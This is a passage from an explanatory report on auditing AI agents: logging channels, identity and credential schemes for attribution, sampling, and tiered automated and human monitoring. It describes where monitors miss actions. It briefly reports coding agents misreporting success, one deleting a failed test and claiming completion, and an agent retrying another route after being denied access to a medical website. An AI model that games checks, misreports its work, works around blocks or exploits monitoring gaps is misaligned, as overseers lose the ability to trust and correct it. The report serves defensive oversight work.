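| Harness | Call and result | Command and printed output | Clicks, typed details, page contents | Call and result |
| Gateway | Call and result | Nothing | Nothing | Call and result |
| Operating system | Connection to the gateway | Script, changed supplier file, VAT connection | Connection to the bank | Connection to the gateway |
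| Network exit | Nothing, if the store is internal | VAT connection | Connection to the bank | Connection to the mail provider |
| Service's audit log | File access, if the store logs reads | VAT service's own entry, if it keeps one | Amount, account, time | Sender, recipient, time |

The gateway's log alone doesn't show the script or the payment. The agent appears to have read an invoice and then told the garage about a payment it never made. An auditor might suspect that the agent made a false statement, or assume that an employee paid by hand. The gateway logged every call it received, but a report that it captured 100% of tool calls would badly mislead readers about how much of the agent's activity was recorded.

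The harness log records all four steps, which makes its gaps harder to notice. It omits the query to the VAT service and the change to the supplier file. If the new account number turned out to be fraudulent, an investigator would find that the agent paid the account printed on the invoice, as the script required. The log would not show that the file had held a different number that morning, or that every later payment to the garage would also go to the wrong account. It also records only what the bank's page displayed after the agent clicked "submit", and the page can show success for a payment that the bank later rejects.

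No single record is enough for this agent, but the insurer doesn't need all six at full detail. Decrypting all web traffic to find the amount of a payment, for example, would be wasteful because the bank already records it. The insurer can choose better by finding the record closest to each effect that matters, then adding the harness log to explain how the agent got there. The closest record is the bank's log for the payment and the mail provider's log for the email. The script needs the operating system's record because no outside service holds the supplier file. Checking the network exit for unexpected connections then takes little effort.

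The insurer will find that some channels have no adequate record. It can then move the action to a channel that has one, for example by replacing the bank's web page with an API that only the gateway can reach, or it can remove the capability. An accounts agent probably doesn't need a shell that can run any script, and a tool that performs only the invoice check would be much easier to log.

### A shared format for the records

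Separate records are useful only if someone can join them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for monitoring data and is developing conventions for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation and includes its start and end times and attributes such as the model's name. A trace is the set of spans for one task. Each span includes the trace's identifier and, except for the first span, the identifier of the span that led to it, so software can arrange the spans as a tree.

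For the invoice, the tree would begin with a span for the agent's run, with a span below it for each call to the model and each tool the agent used. If the harness passes the trace identifier to the gateway along with a call, the gateway can add its own spans to the same tree. The bank's web page has no field for a trace identifier, but the agent could enter a short task number as the payment reference. The insurer could then match the bank's entry to the task by hand or with a script.

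OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to a model and recommend naming each span after the operation and the model. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend the format to agents. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page lists attributes for the Model Context Protocol, including the method, the protocol version and the address of a resource, such as the schema of a customer database. The address shows which resource the agent accessed, but not what it found there.

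Logs omit much of the content unless developers choose to record it. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's conventions advises against capturing user input, model output or "other potentially sensitive and verbose data" by default, partly because large volumes can slow the application. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also makes the event that can store the chat history and parameters opt-in. According to Greptime (2026), a vendor's blog, a developer can connect OpenAI's Python library to OpenTelemetry with one line of code but has to enable the capture of prompts and replies separately.

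This default protects privacy, and most people who use such traces to fix slow software don't need the content. But it is a poor default for accountability, because the insurer's spans could show when the agent called the model and the mail tool but not to whom it wrote. Turning on full content would bring back the privacy risks of a full log. As a compromise, the insurer could leave the general setting off and add the few fields of the minimum record, such as the recipient and the file hash, as attributes of the tool's span.

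The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked as "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry asks makers of existing software that follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting their current version by default and offer the newest one as an option, which avoids breaking customers' dashboards. But two agents in the same firm may then record the same kind of action under different names, and a search for one name will miss the other agent's records. A firm that adopts the conventions should set all its agents to the same version and, after each software update, run a known task to check that the expected fields still arrive.

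### What is known about current practice

There is little evidence on how many agents leave usable records, and the best of it concerns what developers document. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they reviewed gave users detailed action traces with visible reasoning, while six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many of the enterprise agents, public information did not make clear whether anyone could monitor individual runs. Twelve of the 30 agents offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

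These counts describe public documentation up to the end of 2025, and the index excludes companies' internal agents and agents that do only one kind of work, such as coding. The researchers did not test the agents, and a vendor may give paying customers logs that aren't described on its website. The researchers invited the companies to correct the entries within four weeks, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The index is therefore strong evidence that buyers often can't tell from public documents what records an agent will leave, but weaker evidence that the records don't exist.

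The gap matters most for enterprise agents, which made up 13 of the 30. Six of the products in the index can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and run without anyone involved. If nobody watches the run, the stored trace is the only record of it. A buyer should ask the vendor to run a sample task and provide the exported log, since a trace shown on screen may not be available a week later.

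Surveys cover far more organisations but give less detail about the records. New Relic, which sells monitoring products, and the research firm Enterprise Technology Research surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering leaders and practitioners. In *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast*, Young (2026) writes that "a full quarter of organizations" have put agents into production with no monitoring. Young first excludes the 25% of organisations that either haven't deployed agentic AI or don't plan to monitor it, then places the problem within the remaining 75%. The quarter could therefore be a quarter of all organisations or a quarter of that 75%, which would be about 19% of all organisations. The excluded group may also have unmonitored agents, because it includes firms that don't plan to monitor agentic AI.

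The results for the financial sector are similarly uncertain. According to Under30CEO, 22% of financial firms in New Relic's survey run agents without monitoring, based on 278 respondents. Under30CEO also reports that 38% of financial respondents monitor agentic systems, compared with 44% of the wider group. With a sample of that size, the six-point difference could be partly due to chance.

Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring products, surveyed respondents in ten countries. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) reports that 87% called monitoring AI a priority, but 56% said they could not measure things like the quality of a model's responses. While 85% considered it important to have visibility into hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), 58% said they were effective at achieving it. These answers are about whether agents do good work.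 A firm could score every response for quality and still have no record of the payments its agents made.

In Splunk's survey, 57% of respondents said their telemetry (all the monitoring data they collect) had cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. The figure isn't specific to agents, but it suggests that many firms would struggle to pay for full records in six places. Surveys differ on how scattered the data already is. Splunk found that 67% use a single observability platform, while New Relic puts the average at about five tools per organisation. Both may be right if firms count a main platform differently from the narrower tools around it.

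Both companies profit if customers believe they monitor too little, so the more dramatic wording calls for some caution. But the results may also understate the problem, because respondents could answer only for agents they knew about. They were least likely to count agents in purchased software or on a colleague's laptop. Some of the missing agents may belong to the monitoring teams themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports from the Splunk survey that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages. Such an agent needs access to the firm's logs and should have its own row in the inventory.

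## Attributing actions to agents across accounts

Even if the insurer knows every channel and logs each one well, it may not be able to tell which agent took a given action. Services record the account or token behind a request, and accounts rarely match agents one to one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who requested a task, the agent that chose an action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can all be different. The service's log often identifies only the credential.

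### How an action loses its author

At the insurer, six agents query the customer database through one service account. This is convenient because one account needs only one approval and one set of permissions, but the database logs the same name whichever agent sent the query.

Fixed API keys have the same problem. A key is a string of characters that any program with a copy can use. If a developer pastes one key into three harnesses, the database can't distinguish their requests. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, advises against using such keys for agents because they convey no identity and usually stay valid for a long time.

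When an agent uses an employee's token, the log records the agent's actions under the employee's name. Suppose an agent works in the mailbox of an employee called Keller. His manager may blame him for an email that the agent sent and he never saw, or Keller may plausibly blame the agent for an email he wrote himself. Timing gives some clues, since no person sends 300 requests in a minute, but it is less useful if Keller was working in the same mailbox while the agent ran.

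An agent with several accounts looks like several actors. If it reads customer records through a database login, a cloud role and a mailbox, counting the records by account gives three modest figures instead of one large one. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. An organisation can't apply such a limit until it knows which accounts belong to the agent.

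Delegation raises a different difficulty because more than one agent contributes to the action. A log may record the second agent's call but not who began the task, as in the chain that Nian and colleagues describe. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, observe that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events and don't consistently represent delegation. A "parent agent" field helps, but one field may not be enough, since an agent can combine work from two others in a single action. The field may also be wrong, because the requesting agent may have supplied the parent's name without any check. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, systems rarely verify the trust relationships in such chains cryptographically.

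Attributing actions to agents by hand is unrealistic in a large firm. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite estimates that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, and by as much as 144 to 1. These figures don't count agents alone, since they include service accounts, API tokens and devices. But an investigator has to search among all of these identities.

### Four remedies and where they break

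The insurer can start by giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, such as `spiffe://insurer.example/claims/agent-07`. The format comes from SPIFFE, a widely used standard for identifying software. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent and want it to stay the same for as long as the identity exists. They treat an agent as a "workload", meaning a piece of running software. A firm could read this loosely and give twenty copies of the claims agent a single identifier, which would recreate the shared account. The identifier should therefore distinguish each running copy.

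Any program can write any identifier into a log, so an agent also needs a credential that proves it is entitled to its identifier. At an IETF (2026) meeting in June, Rosomakho, who co-wrote the draft, said that authentication must rely on a credential and not on an identifier alone. When the agent starts, an issuing service checks signals such as which software is running and where, then gives the agent a certificate tied to a private key. The harness signs requests with the key, and the receiving service verifies the signature. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to credentials, because hidden instructions in a document could lead the model to disclose them.

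They recommend short-lived credentials mainly to limit the damage from theft, but these can also help with attribution, especially if the insurer issues a new one for each task. Suppose the issuing service gives agent 07 a credential for task 9120 at 14:01, valid for fifteen minutes. Any action under that credential then belongs to task 9120, unless the harness reused it for another task or someone stole it before it expired. But only the issuing service's log connects the credential to the task, so the insurer must keep that log for as long as it keeps the logs of the services the agent used.

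When an older system accepts only a password, an agent can exchange its own credential for that password, but the system then records only the password's account. The insurer can still work out which agent acted if it recorded the exchange and let only one agent hold the password at a time. If two agents held it when the action occurred, the records don't show which one acted.

For work on a person's behalf, the insurer needs a token that names both the person and the agent. OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, can provide one:

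1. The agent sends Keller to the authorization server, where he signs in and approves the access it wants.
2. The server returns a code to the agent.
3. The agent presents the code together with its own credential.
4. The server issues an access token with Keller in the `sub` field and the agent in the `client_id` field.

The mail service can then log "agent 07 for Keller", and the agent never needs his password. But if the service saves only the `sub` field, its log will look as if Keller acted alone.

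The agent's name can also disappear when a tool calls another service. Kasselman and colleagues say the tool shouldn't forward the agent's token, because a thief could then use it elsewhere. The tool should instead trade it for a new token meant for that service, through OAuth token exchange. But the tool is now the client requesting access, so unless the authorization server copies the agent's identifier into the new token, that token may identify Keller and the tool but not the agent.

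Attributing actions is harder across organisations, because they usually run their own authorization servers. Kasselman and colleagues propose a chain of exchanges between the servers, while a separate IETF draft on delegation between organisations lists requirements for a solution without specifying one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents under rules that several organisations have agreed, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. The insurer can impose identifiers on its own agents and ask for them in a contract with a garage. If a customer's personal assistant contacts the insurer's website, the insurer can record only what the assistant presents.

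The last remedy is a correlation identifier, which the harness creates at the start of a task and attaches to every call. Each system must log the identifier and pass it on. If one doesn't, later log entries may not be traceable to the task. For example, a proxy may strip a header it doesn't recognise, or a nightly job may combine 200 requests into a single entry. Proxies can also hide the agent's identity, because many end the agent's encrypted connection and open a new one, so the service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. In such cases, Kasselman and colleagues recommend attaching a signature to the request itself, since it can survive the change of connection.

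All four remedies are weakest at services that accept only a user login, such as the bank's web page, which accepts neither an agent's identifier nor its token. The insurer could buy a separate login for each agent, although some suppliers charge per user or require each login to belong to a named person. It could also let agents take turns using one login and record when each agent's turn starts and ends. If the bank offers an API that accepts agent credentials, moving the payments there is better than either option, because the insurer no longer has to assume that nobody else used the password.

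### Five log lines, read twice

In this constructed example, an investigator at the insurer has five log lines from three systems. The six agents share the account `svc-claims`, and `keller` belongs to Keller, who lets an agent use it.

| Line | Time | System | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:08 | Claims database | `svc-claims` | Read file of customer 3317 |
| 2 | 14:02:11 | Claims database | `svc-claims` | Read file of customer 5082 |
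| 3 | 14:02:40 | Document store | `keller` | Created `summary.pdf` |
| 4 | 14:03:05 | Mail gateway | `keller` | Sent `summary.pdf` to an outside assessor |
| 5 | 14:03:20 | Claims database | `svc-claims` | Closed claim of customer 3317 |

The investigator can tell from these lines only that something with access to `svc-claims` read two files and closed a claim, and that someone or something using Keller's account created a file and sent one with the same name. If both systems log a file hash, the investigator can confirm that it was the same file. The investigator might still assume that the agent read two customers' files, Keller put both into a summary and sent it outside the firm, and the agent then closed the claim it had just read. An investigator who assumes this might open a privacy case against Keller and see nothing odd about the closed claim.

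If the harness had attached a correlation identifier to every call and all three systems had kept it, lines 1, 3 and 4 would contain `task-9120`, and lines 2 and 5 would contain `task-9127`. As far as these systems show, the task that sent the summary read only customer 3317's file, so the lines would no longer suggest that customer 5082's data left the firm. But the closed claim would now look suspicious, because task 9127 read one customer's file and closed another customer's claim.

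| Question | Without the identifier | With the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task that sent the email also read customer 5082's file? | Unknown | No such read in these logs |
| Did the task that closed the claim read that customer's file first? | Apparently | No such read in these logs |
| Which agent ran each task? | Unknown | Unknown without the harness log |
| Did Keller approve the email? | Unknown | Unknown without a record of his approval |

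The identifier groups the lines but doesn't show which agent acted or for whom. For that, the investigator needs the harness log, which might show that agent 07 ran task 9120 for Keller and agent 11 ran task 9127. The grouping is also only as reliable as the harness. If a bug made the harness reuse an old identifier for the next task, the five lines would appear to belong together when they didn't.

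If the mail gateway had dropped the identifier, nothing in line 4 would link it to the other lines. A matching hash would still show that the PDF came from task 9120, but Keller could have attached it to an email himself, so the sender would be in doubt, as in Zhao's case of the fourth email.

### The IETF draft on agent identity

Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, combine most of these remedies in a model called the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. A firm can spread the model's functions across several products. The layers, from the bottom up, are identifiers, credentials, the process that issues credentials, authentication (proving who is calling) and authorization (deciding what the caller may do). Each layer depends on the ones below it. Monitoring builds on these layers, and the firm sets policies for every layer and checks compliance.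 The order matters to an auditor because if six agents share a credential, even careful logging higher up will record the wrong identity.

By 9 September 2026, WIMSE, the IETF's working group on software identity, had adopted the July text by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft. Such drafts are non-binding works in progress, so the details may still change.

IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article by one of the drafters, argues that the industry has "an assembly gap", not a standards gap, because it already knows how to identify software. That is fair for OAuth, but less so for the newer parts. In June 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments* page still listed the WIMSE architecture, identifier and credential specifications as drafts. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS for agents that act on their own behalf, but its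 monitoring section was still marked "TODO" in the August text on the IETF site.

The July draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires audit events to record at least seven items:

1. The agent's authenticated identifier
2. The user or system it acts for, if any
3. The resource or tool
4. The action requested and the authorization decision
5. The time and a correlation identifier for the transaction or request
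6. Any security assessment or risk state that influenced the decision
7. Any later restriction or withdrawal of access, and its cause

A record with all seven items could still omit what the action did. If agent 07 sends two emails for Keller, one to a clinic and one to a newspaper, the entries could be identical except for the time and the correlation identifier. The list omits the recipient, as Zhao noted, but also the attachment and the result, so an auditor couldn't tell whether an authorised email was ever delivered. A firm can also satisfy the fifth item by using a new number for every request, which would not have linked the five lines above.

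The draft's omission of arguments from its list is partly defensible because its subject is authorization, the seven items are a minimum, and arguments can contain sensitive data. The draft also requires enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behaviour afterwards, and a firm that logged only the seven items would probably not meet that requirement. Still, implementers tend to build from the list rather than the general requirement above it, so the list should include a few arguments, at least for actions that send data or money out of the firm.

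Some of the mechanisms in the draft could help fill the gap. One method of signing web requests covers a hash of the request's content. If the content includes the recipient and the insurer has kept a copy of the request, the insurer can later use the signature to check that copy. Transaction tokens, which services pass along internally in place of the original access token, can include details such as a payment amount, and nobody can reuse them with a different amount.

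The draft is stricter about approval. Many harnesses ask the user to confirm a sensitive action before taking it. Kasselman and colleagues say that this confirmation isn't authorization in itself, and that the agent must tie it to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. If Keller clicks "Send" in the agent's window, the harness draws the button, registers the click and writes the log entry. A fault in the harness could create the entry without a click, and nobody outside the harness could tell. Under the draft, the agent should instead ask the server to contact Keller directly, for example through a prompt on his phone, so that his answer never passes through the agent.

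This rule gives an auditor much better evidence but interrupts people more. Keller may accept a phone prompt before a large payment, but if he gets forty a day, he will soon approve them without reading. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol the draft suggests for these prompts is also poorly suited to confirming actions halfway through a task. The insurer could ask for one grant that covers a batch of named recipients and files, and prompt individually only for actions outside it.

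In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem through its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. Kurtz and Krawiecka reported in April 2026 that the centre had started a project that year on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and took this as a sign that authoritative US standards would follow. Firms can't yet audit against a project at such an early stage. The centre specialises in practical solutions based on existing standards, so it may well produce worked examples rather than a new type of token.

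### Whether agents should have persistent identities

A credential issued for one task can show who acted at 14:03, but linking that action to what the agent did in March requires an identity that lasts across tasks. With one, if the insurer finds in June that agent 11 has been closing the wrong claims, it can search for everything the agent has done since it was installed and withdraw its access everywhere at once. A garage that receives a strange email can also report the agent by name.

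An agent should keep the same identity when its model changes, or its history would restart with every upgrade. The version field in the minimum record then shows which model agent 11 ran on in March and which in June.

The most immediate objection is cost. If 200 agents each needed an account in 15 services, the insurer would have to manage 3,000 accounts and perhaps pay for 3,000 seats. Delegated tokens reduce this to 200 identities, but all 15 services must then accept the tokens and log both names, and many won't. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which someone could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that the person had delegated it and contest it afterwards. There may be more, since firms don't publish everything they build, but it would be unwise to assume that building such a system is routine. The insurer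 could begin with agents that can move money or send customer data outside the firm.

Privacy is a more serious objection for agents that serve one person. If a personal assistant shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a newspaper, an auditor can join their records, but the three can also combine their logs into a profile of its owner, even if none of them knows her name. Kasselman and colleagues want tokens to disclose as little personal data as possible and recommend narrower, derived tokens between services to make such matching harder. The assistant could also use a different identifier at each service, with only the issuer able to connect them. This would protect its owner from profiling by the services, but the issuer would hold a list of every service the assistant has used, so it would need strict rules on who can see the list and when to delete it.

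Some agents exist too briefly for anyone to register them. A sub-agent may run for forty seconds, while approving a new service account can take days. Kasselman and colleagues expect software to issue credentials automatically and at high turnover, which would remove this delay. But sub-agents don't each need a permanent entry. The insurer could register the claims agent once, with an owner and a list of permissions, and let the issuing service give each sub-agent a temporary identifier that includes its parent's. After a sub-agent ended, the issuing service's log would still show which agent started it and for which task.

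## Handling the volume: storage, sampling and automated review

A firm can record every action and attribute each one correctly, yet leave almost all the entries unread. The volume is largest at companies that develop agents. In September 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how well the company oversees agents on its own systems. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

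If each of the 30,000 agents takes 1,000 actions a day, together they take 30 million a day. The assumed rate is close to Anthropic's own count, which Mint reports as more than 1 billion agent decisions in August, or about 1,075 per agent a day. A "decision" may not match an action exactly.

### The cost of storing and the cost of reading

A compact record of one action, with its arguments and a short result, might take 5 KB, so a day's log would take 150 GB. If the harness instead saves the model's whole context, meaning all the text the model had as input when it chose the action, a record might take 400 KB and the day's log 12 TB. The table below assumes that storing a terabyte costs $20 a month, that having a model read a million tokens costs $1, and that a token is four bytes.

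| | 5 KB an action | 400 KB an action |
|---|---|---|
| One day's log | 150 GB | 12 TB |
| Six months of logs | 27 TB | 2,200 TB |
| Monthly bill for storing six months of logs | $550 | $44,000 |
| Cost for a model to read one day's log once | $37,500 | $3 million |

In both columns, reading a month's records once costs about 2,000 times the monthly storage bill. Srikumar and Nguyen describe retaining and processing everything as impractical, but on these assumptions the main obstacle is processing. The firm can afford to store far more records than it can afford to read, so even a complete log may be only partly monitored.

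Reading the log after an incident is expensive too. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reports that OpenAI is reviewing vast amounts of data to find out how far its agents intruded into other organisations' systems, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day.

The volume can also grow quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures its researchers' use of agents by what it would cost at list prices. Between September and October, the median researcher's use grew by 62%, to $2,400 a day, and use at the 90th percentile slightly more than doubled, to $23,000 a day. Cost is only a rough guide to the number of actions, and one month is a short period. If a log of 150 GB a day also grew by 62% in a month, it would reach 243 GB a day.

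The insurer's position is much easier. If it has 200 agents, the same assumptions give 1 GB of compact records a day, or 80 GB with full context, so it has little reason to discard anything to save space. Reading a day's log would cost $250 for the compact records or $20,000 with full context.

### Ways to shrink the log

The crudest way to save storage is truncation, where the harness keeps only the first, say, 2,000 characters of each argument and result. Programs often print the cause of a failure at the end of their output, so the log may keep the progress messages and lose the error. If the harness also records the length and hash of the full text, an investigator can at least see that something is missing.

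Most of the 400 KB repeats what the previous request contained. Storing only the changes could therefore reduce 12 TB towards 150 GB, in principle without losing anything. But each record then depends on the ones before it, so if entry 212 of a task is missing, nobody can reliably rebuild the context from entry 213 on. Some harnesses also replace the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Unless they log the replacement, the rebuilt context will include text that the model was no longer being sent. Saving a full copy of the context every fifty steps limits both problems.

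Deduplication removes repetition across tasks. If 500 agents open the same claims manual, the store keeps one copy and 500 references to it. Mistakenly deleting that copy then damages 500 records. Merging repeated events is riskier than merging repeated content. If the log drops the count and the times, 300 identical reads of a customer's file will look like one read, and the repetition may have been the only sign that something was wrong.

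Short retention saves space but limits later searches to the records that remain. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. That search depended on Anthropic having kept the transcripts.

Sampling keeps or drops whole sessions, where a session is the record of one task from start to finish. If the firm samples at the start of a task, the harness decides at random, before the first action, whether to keep the session. The sample is representative, so the firm can use it to estimate how common a problem is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. At that rate, a random 1,000 sessions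 would contain about 20 such cases, enough to place the rate between roughly 1% and 3%. But the harness decides before anything has gone wrong, so a 1% sample discards about 99% of the serious incidents.

Alternatively, the firm can sample after it knows the outcome. It holds each session in temporary storage until the task ends, then keeps the sessions that failed or had blocked calls, plus a few ordinary ones. This saves many more of the useful records, but the firm needs enough storage for every unfinished task, and some run for days. Failures are also overrepresented in the sample, so to estimate how common they are, the firm must correct for the rate at which it kept each kind of session.

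A bigger weakness of the second method is that it relies on someone or something recognising a bad outcome. In one of Zhang's examples, a coding agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete, so a rule that keeps only failures would probably have discarded that session.

The firm can apply these methods only to the bulky context and still keep the 5 KB record of every action, as in the insurer's two-part log.

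### What a random sample can catch

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that firms learn from cybersecurity, where NetFlow, a protocol for summarising network traffic, lets a firm log perhaps one packet in 1,000. That is enough to reveal a large file transfer, which consists of many thousands of packets. But a firm that logged one agent action in 1,000 would almost certainly miss a single email that sent a customer's medical report to the wrong person.

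A short formula gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one bad session. If the firm samples a share *p* of all sessions, each bad session escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *k* bad sessions, all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Bad sessions | 0.1% sample | 1% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
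| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the firm selects each session independently. If the firm instead picks 1% of its agents at random and keeps all their sessions, and one faulty agent produced all 300 bad sessions, the chance of catching any of them is only 1%. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad session in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the 95% in the table falls to 78%.

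Sampling whole sessions rather than individual actions also matters. Suppose an agent reads a customer's file, summarizes it and emails the summary outside the firm. If the firm keeps a random 1% of individual actions, the chance of keeping all three steps is one in a million.

A clean sample can also reassure people more than it should. If a firm reviews 3,000 random sessions and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 is bad. If the firm runs 100,000 sessions a day, there could still be nearly 100 bad ones among them.

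### Rules for rare and serious acts

To have a 95% chance of catching one disastrous payment by random sampling, the insurer would have to review 95% of its sessions. Selecting actions by what they do takes much less work. The insurer could check every payment to a new bank account, every deletion of more than a hundred records and every email that sends a medical file to an unfamiliar address. It can apply most of these rules using only the fields in its minimum record, without having a model read the full context first.

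Other rules can use the order of events. An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare website while gathering public data on medical spending. When the agent was denied access by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic interviewed about the case by The Indian Express, argues that a monitor should treat a refusal followed by a second attempt as a red flag. This rule would also flag many harmless retries, such as those after a mistyped file name, so it works better for sending a session to closer review than for stopping the agent.

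A firm can't write rules for problems it hasn't thought of, so it also needs a random sample of the sessions its rules don't flag. It can turn what it finds there into new rules. The four evaluations in Anthropic's search show that finding problems this way can take a long time when the sample is small. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), those evaluations were in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%.

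In theory, random review might also discourage violations. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can break a rule and try to hide it. In the model, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives, the agent doesn't know beforehand which actions the auditor will check, and the provider can set strong enough penalties in the agent's objective. More frequent audits also give any remaining violators a stronger reason to hide what they did, so a falling detection rate may not mean fewer violations. Gans and Holden didn't test this on real agents, and it is unclear how far current agents respond to incentives this way. Still, it takes little effort to hide from the agent which actions will be checked.

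### Tiered review

Tiered review runs a check that uses little compute on every action. A model that uses more compute then examines the actions the check flags, and people examine the cases that remain.

The best figures on how much computation automated review requires come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are models trained using a written set of rules to recognise dangerous content in conversations with Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude.

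Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then split the work into two stages in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In one design, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic cost $100, the pair would cost about $43. The first stage would account for $33 of that, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings.

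They replaced it with a probe, a simple calculation on internal values that the protected model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This may not be directly comparable with the earlier 23.7%, because the same filter adds proportionally less computation to a larger model. But Cunningham and colleagues also compare the two systems directly, and find that the new one needs 3.5% as much computation as its predecessor. Applying that ratio to 23.7% gives about 0.8%, so the claim of roughly 1% is plausible.

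Anthropic built these classifiers to stop people from using jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A payment to the wrong account contains no dangerous text, so a monitor needs details of the task, the approval and the supplier's usual account number to judge it. The 1% figure is good evidence that tiered review can add little overhead, but it doesn't show that a system with so little overhead would detect a harmful action by an agent.

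The insurer probably couldn't copy the probe either, because providers don't usually expose a model's internal values through their APIs. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the two-stage system without a probe costs about eight times as much as the one with it. The insurer's best first stage may be ordinary rules on the log's fields, with a small model for free text such as emails.

A bad action that the first stage fails to flag never reaches the later stages. If each of three stages catches 90% of the bad actions it receives, the three together catch only 73%. The first stage should therefore flag generously, which it can do without disrupting anyone's work because a flag triggers another check instead of blocking the action.

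Anthropic also uses several stages for its own agents. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action before it runs, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, or nearly 700 a day. A separate offline system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, about 50 of which reach people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the offline flag rate as one to two transcripts per 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 flags a week would mean the offline system covers 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

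### How much people can review

Even a very low flag rate can overwhelm human reviewers. A monitor that flags 0.01% of 30 million daily actions produces 3,000 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, they take 500 hours to review. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day gets through 36 alerts, so the firm needs about 83 reviewers on duty seven days a week. Reviews will probably take longer if the reviewer has to compare logs from several systems. The insurer's 200,000 actions would produce 20 alerts, or a little over three hours of work.

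Most alerts are likely to be false. Suppose 30 of the 30 million actions are harmful, and the monitor catches 27 of them but also wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones. Reviewers will see about 3,000 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real. After a hundred false alarms in a row, they may not look carefully at the next alert.

Some evidence suggests that people perform poorly at a similar task. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, reports on Anthropic's trial of automatic approval in its coding tool with 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97% of the requests they saw. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. The testers were approving an agent's steps as it worked, so a trained analyst who reviews a log without that pressure may do better, and Anthropic sells the automated check. But the gap is so large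 that it would be unwise to assume a human reviewer is the most reliable stage.

Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, warns that this kind of decline may never appear in a compliance report. The report will show that a person closed every alert, but not how carefully they read each one. The insurer could mix a few known violations into the queue each week and count how many its reviewers find.

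Grouping related alerts reduces reviewers' workload with less risk than raising the alert threshold. If one faulty update causes 200 agents to make the same error, a reviewer can handle the alerts as a single case. The firm should also record how many alerts expire unread, because otherwise an overloaded queue can look the same as a quiet one.

The capacity to review alerts also depends on when staff are working. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's alerts to the people responsible work only during office hours, except for its most advanced training runs. If the office opened at nine on Monday, an alert raised at seven on Friday evening would wait 62 hours. That delay may be acceptable for an investigation but is far too long for stopping an agent.

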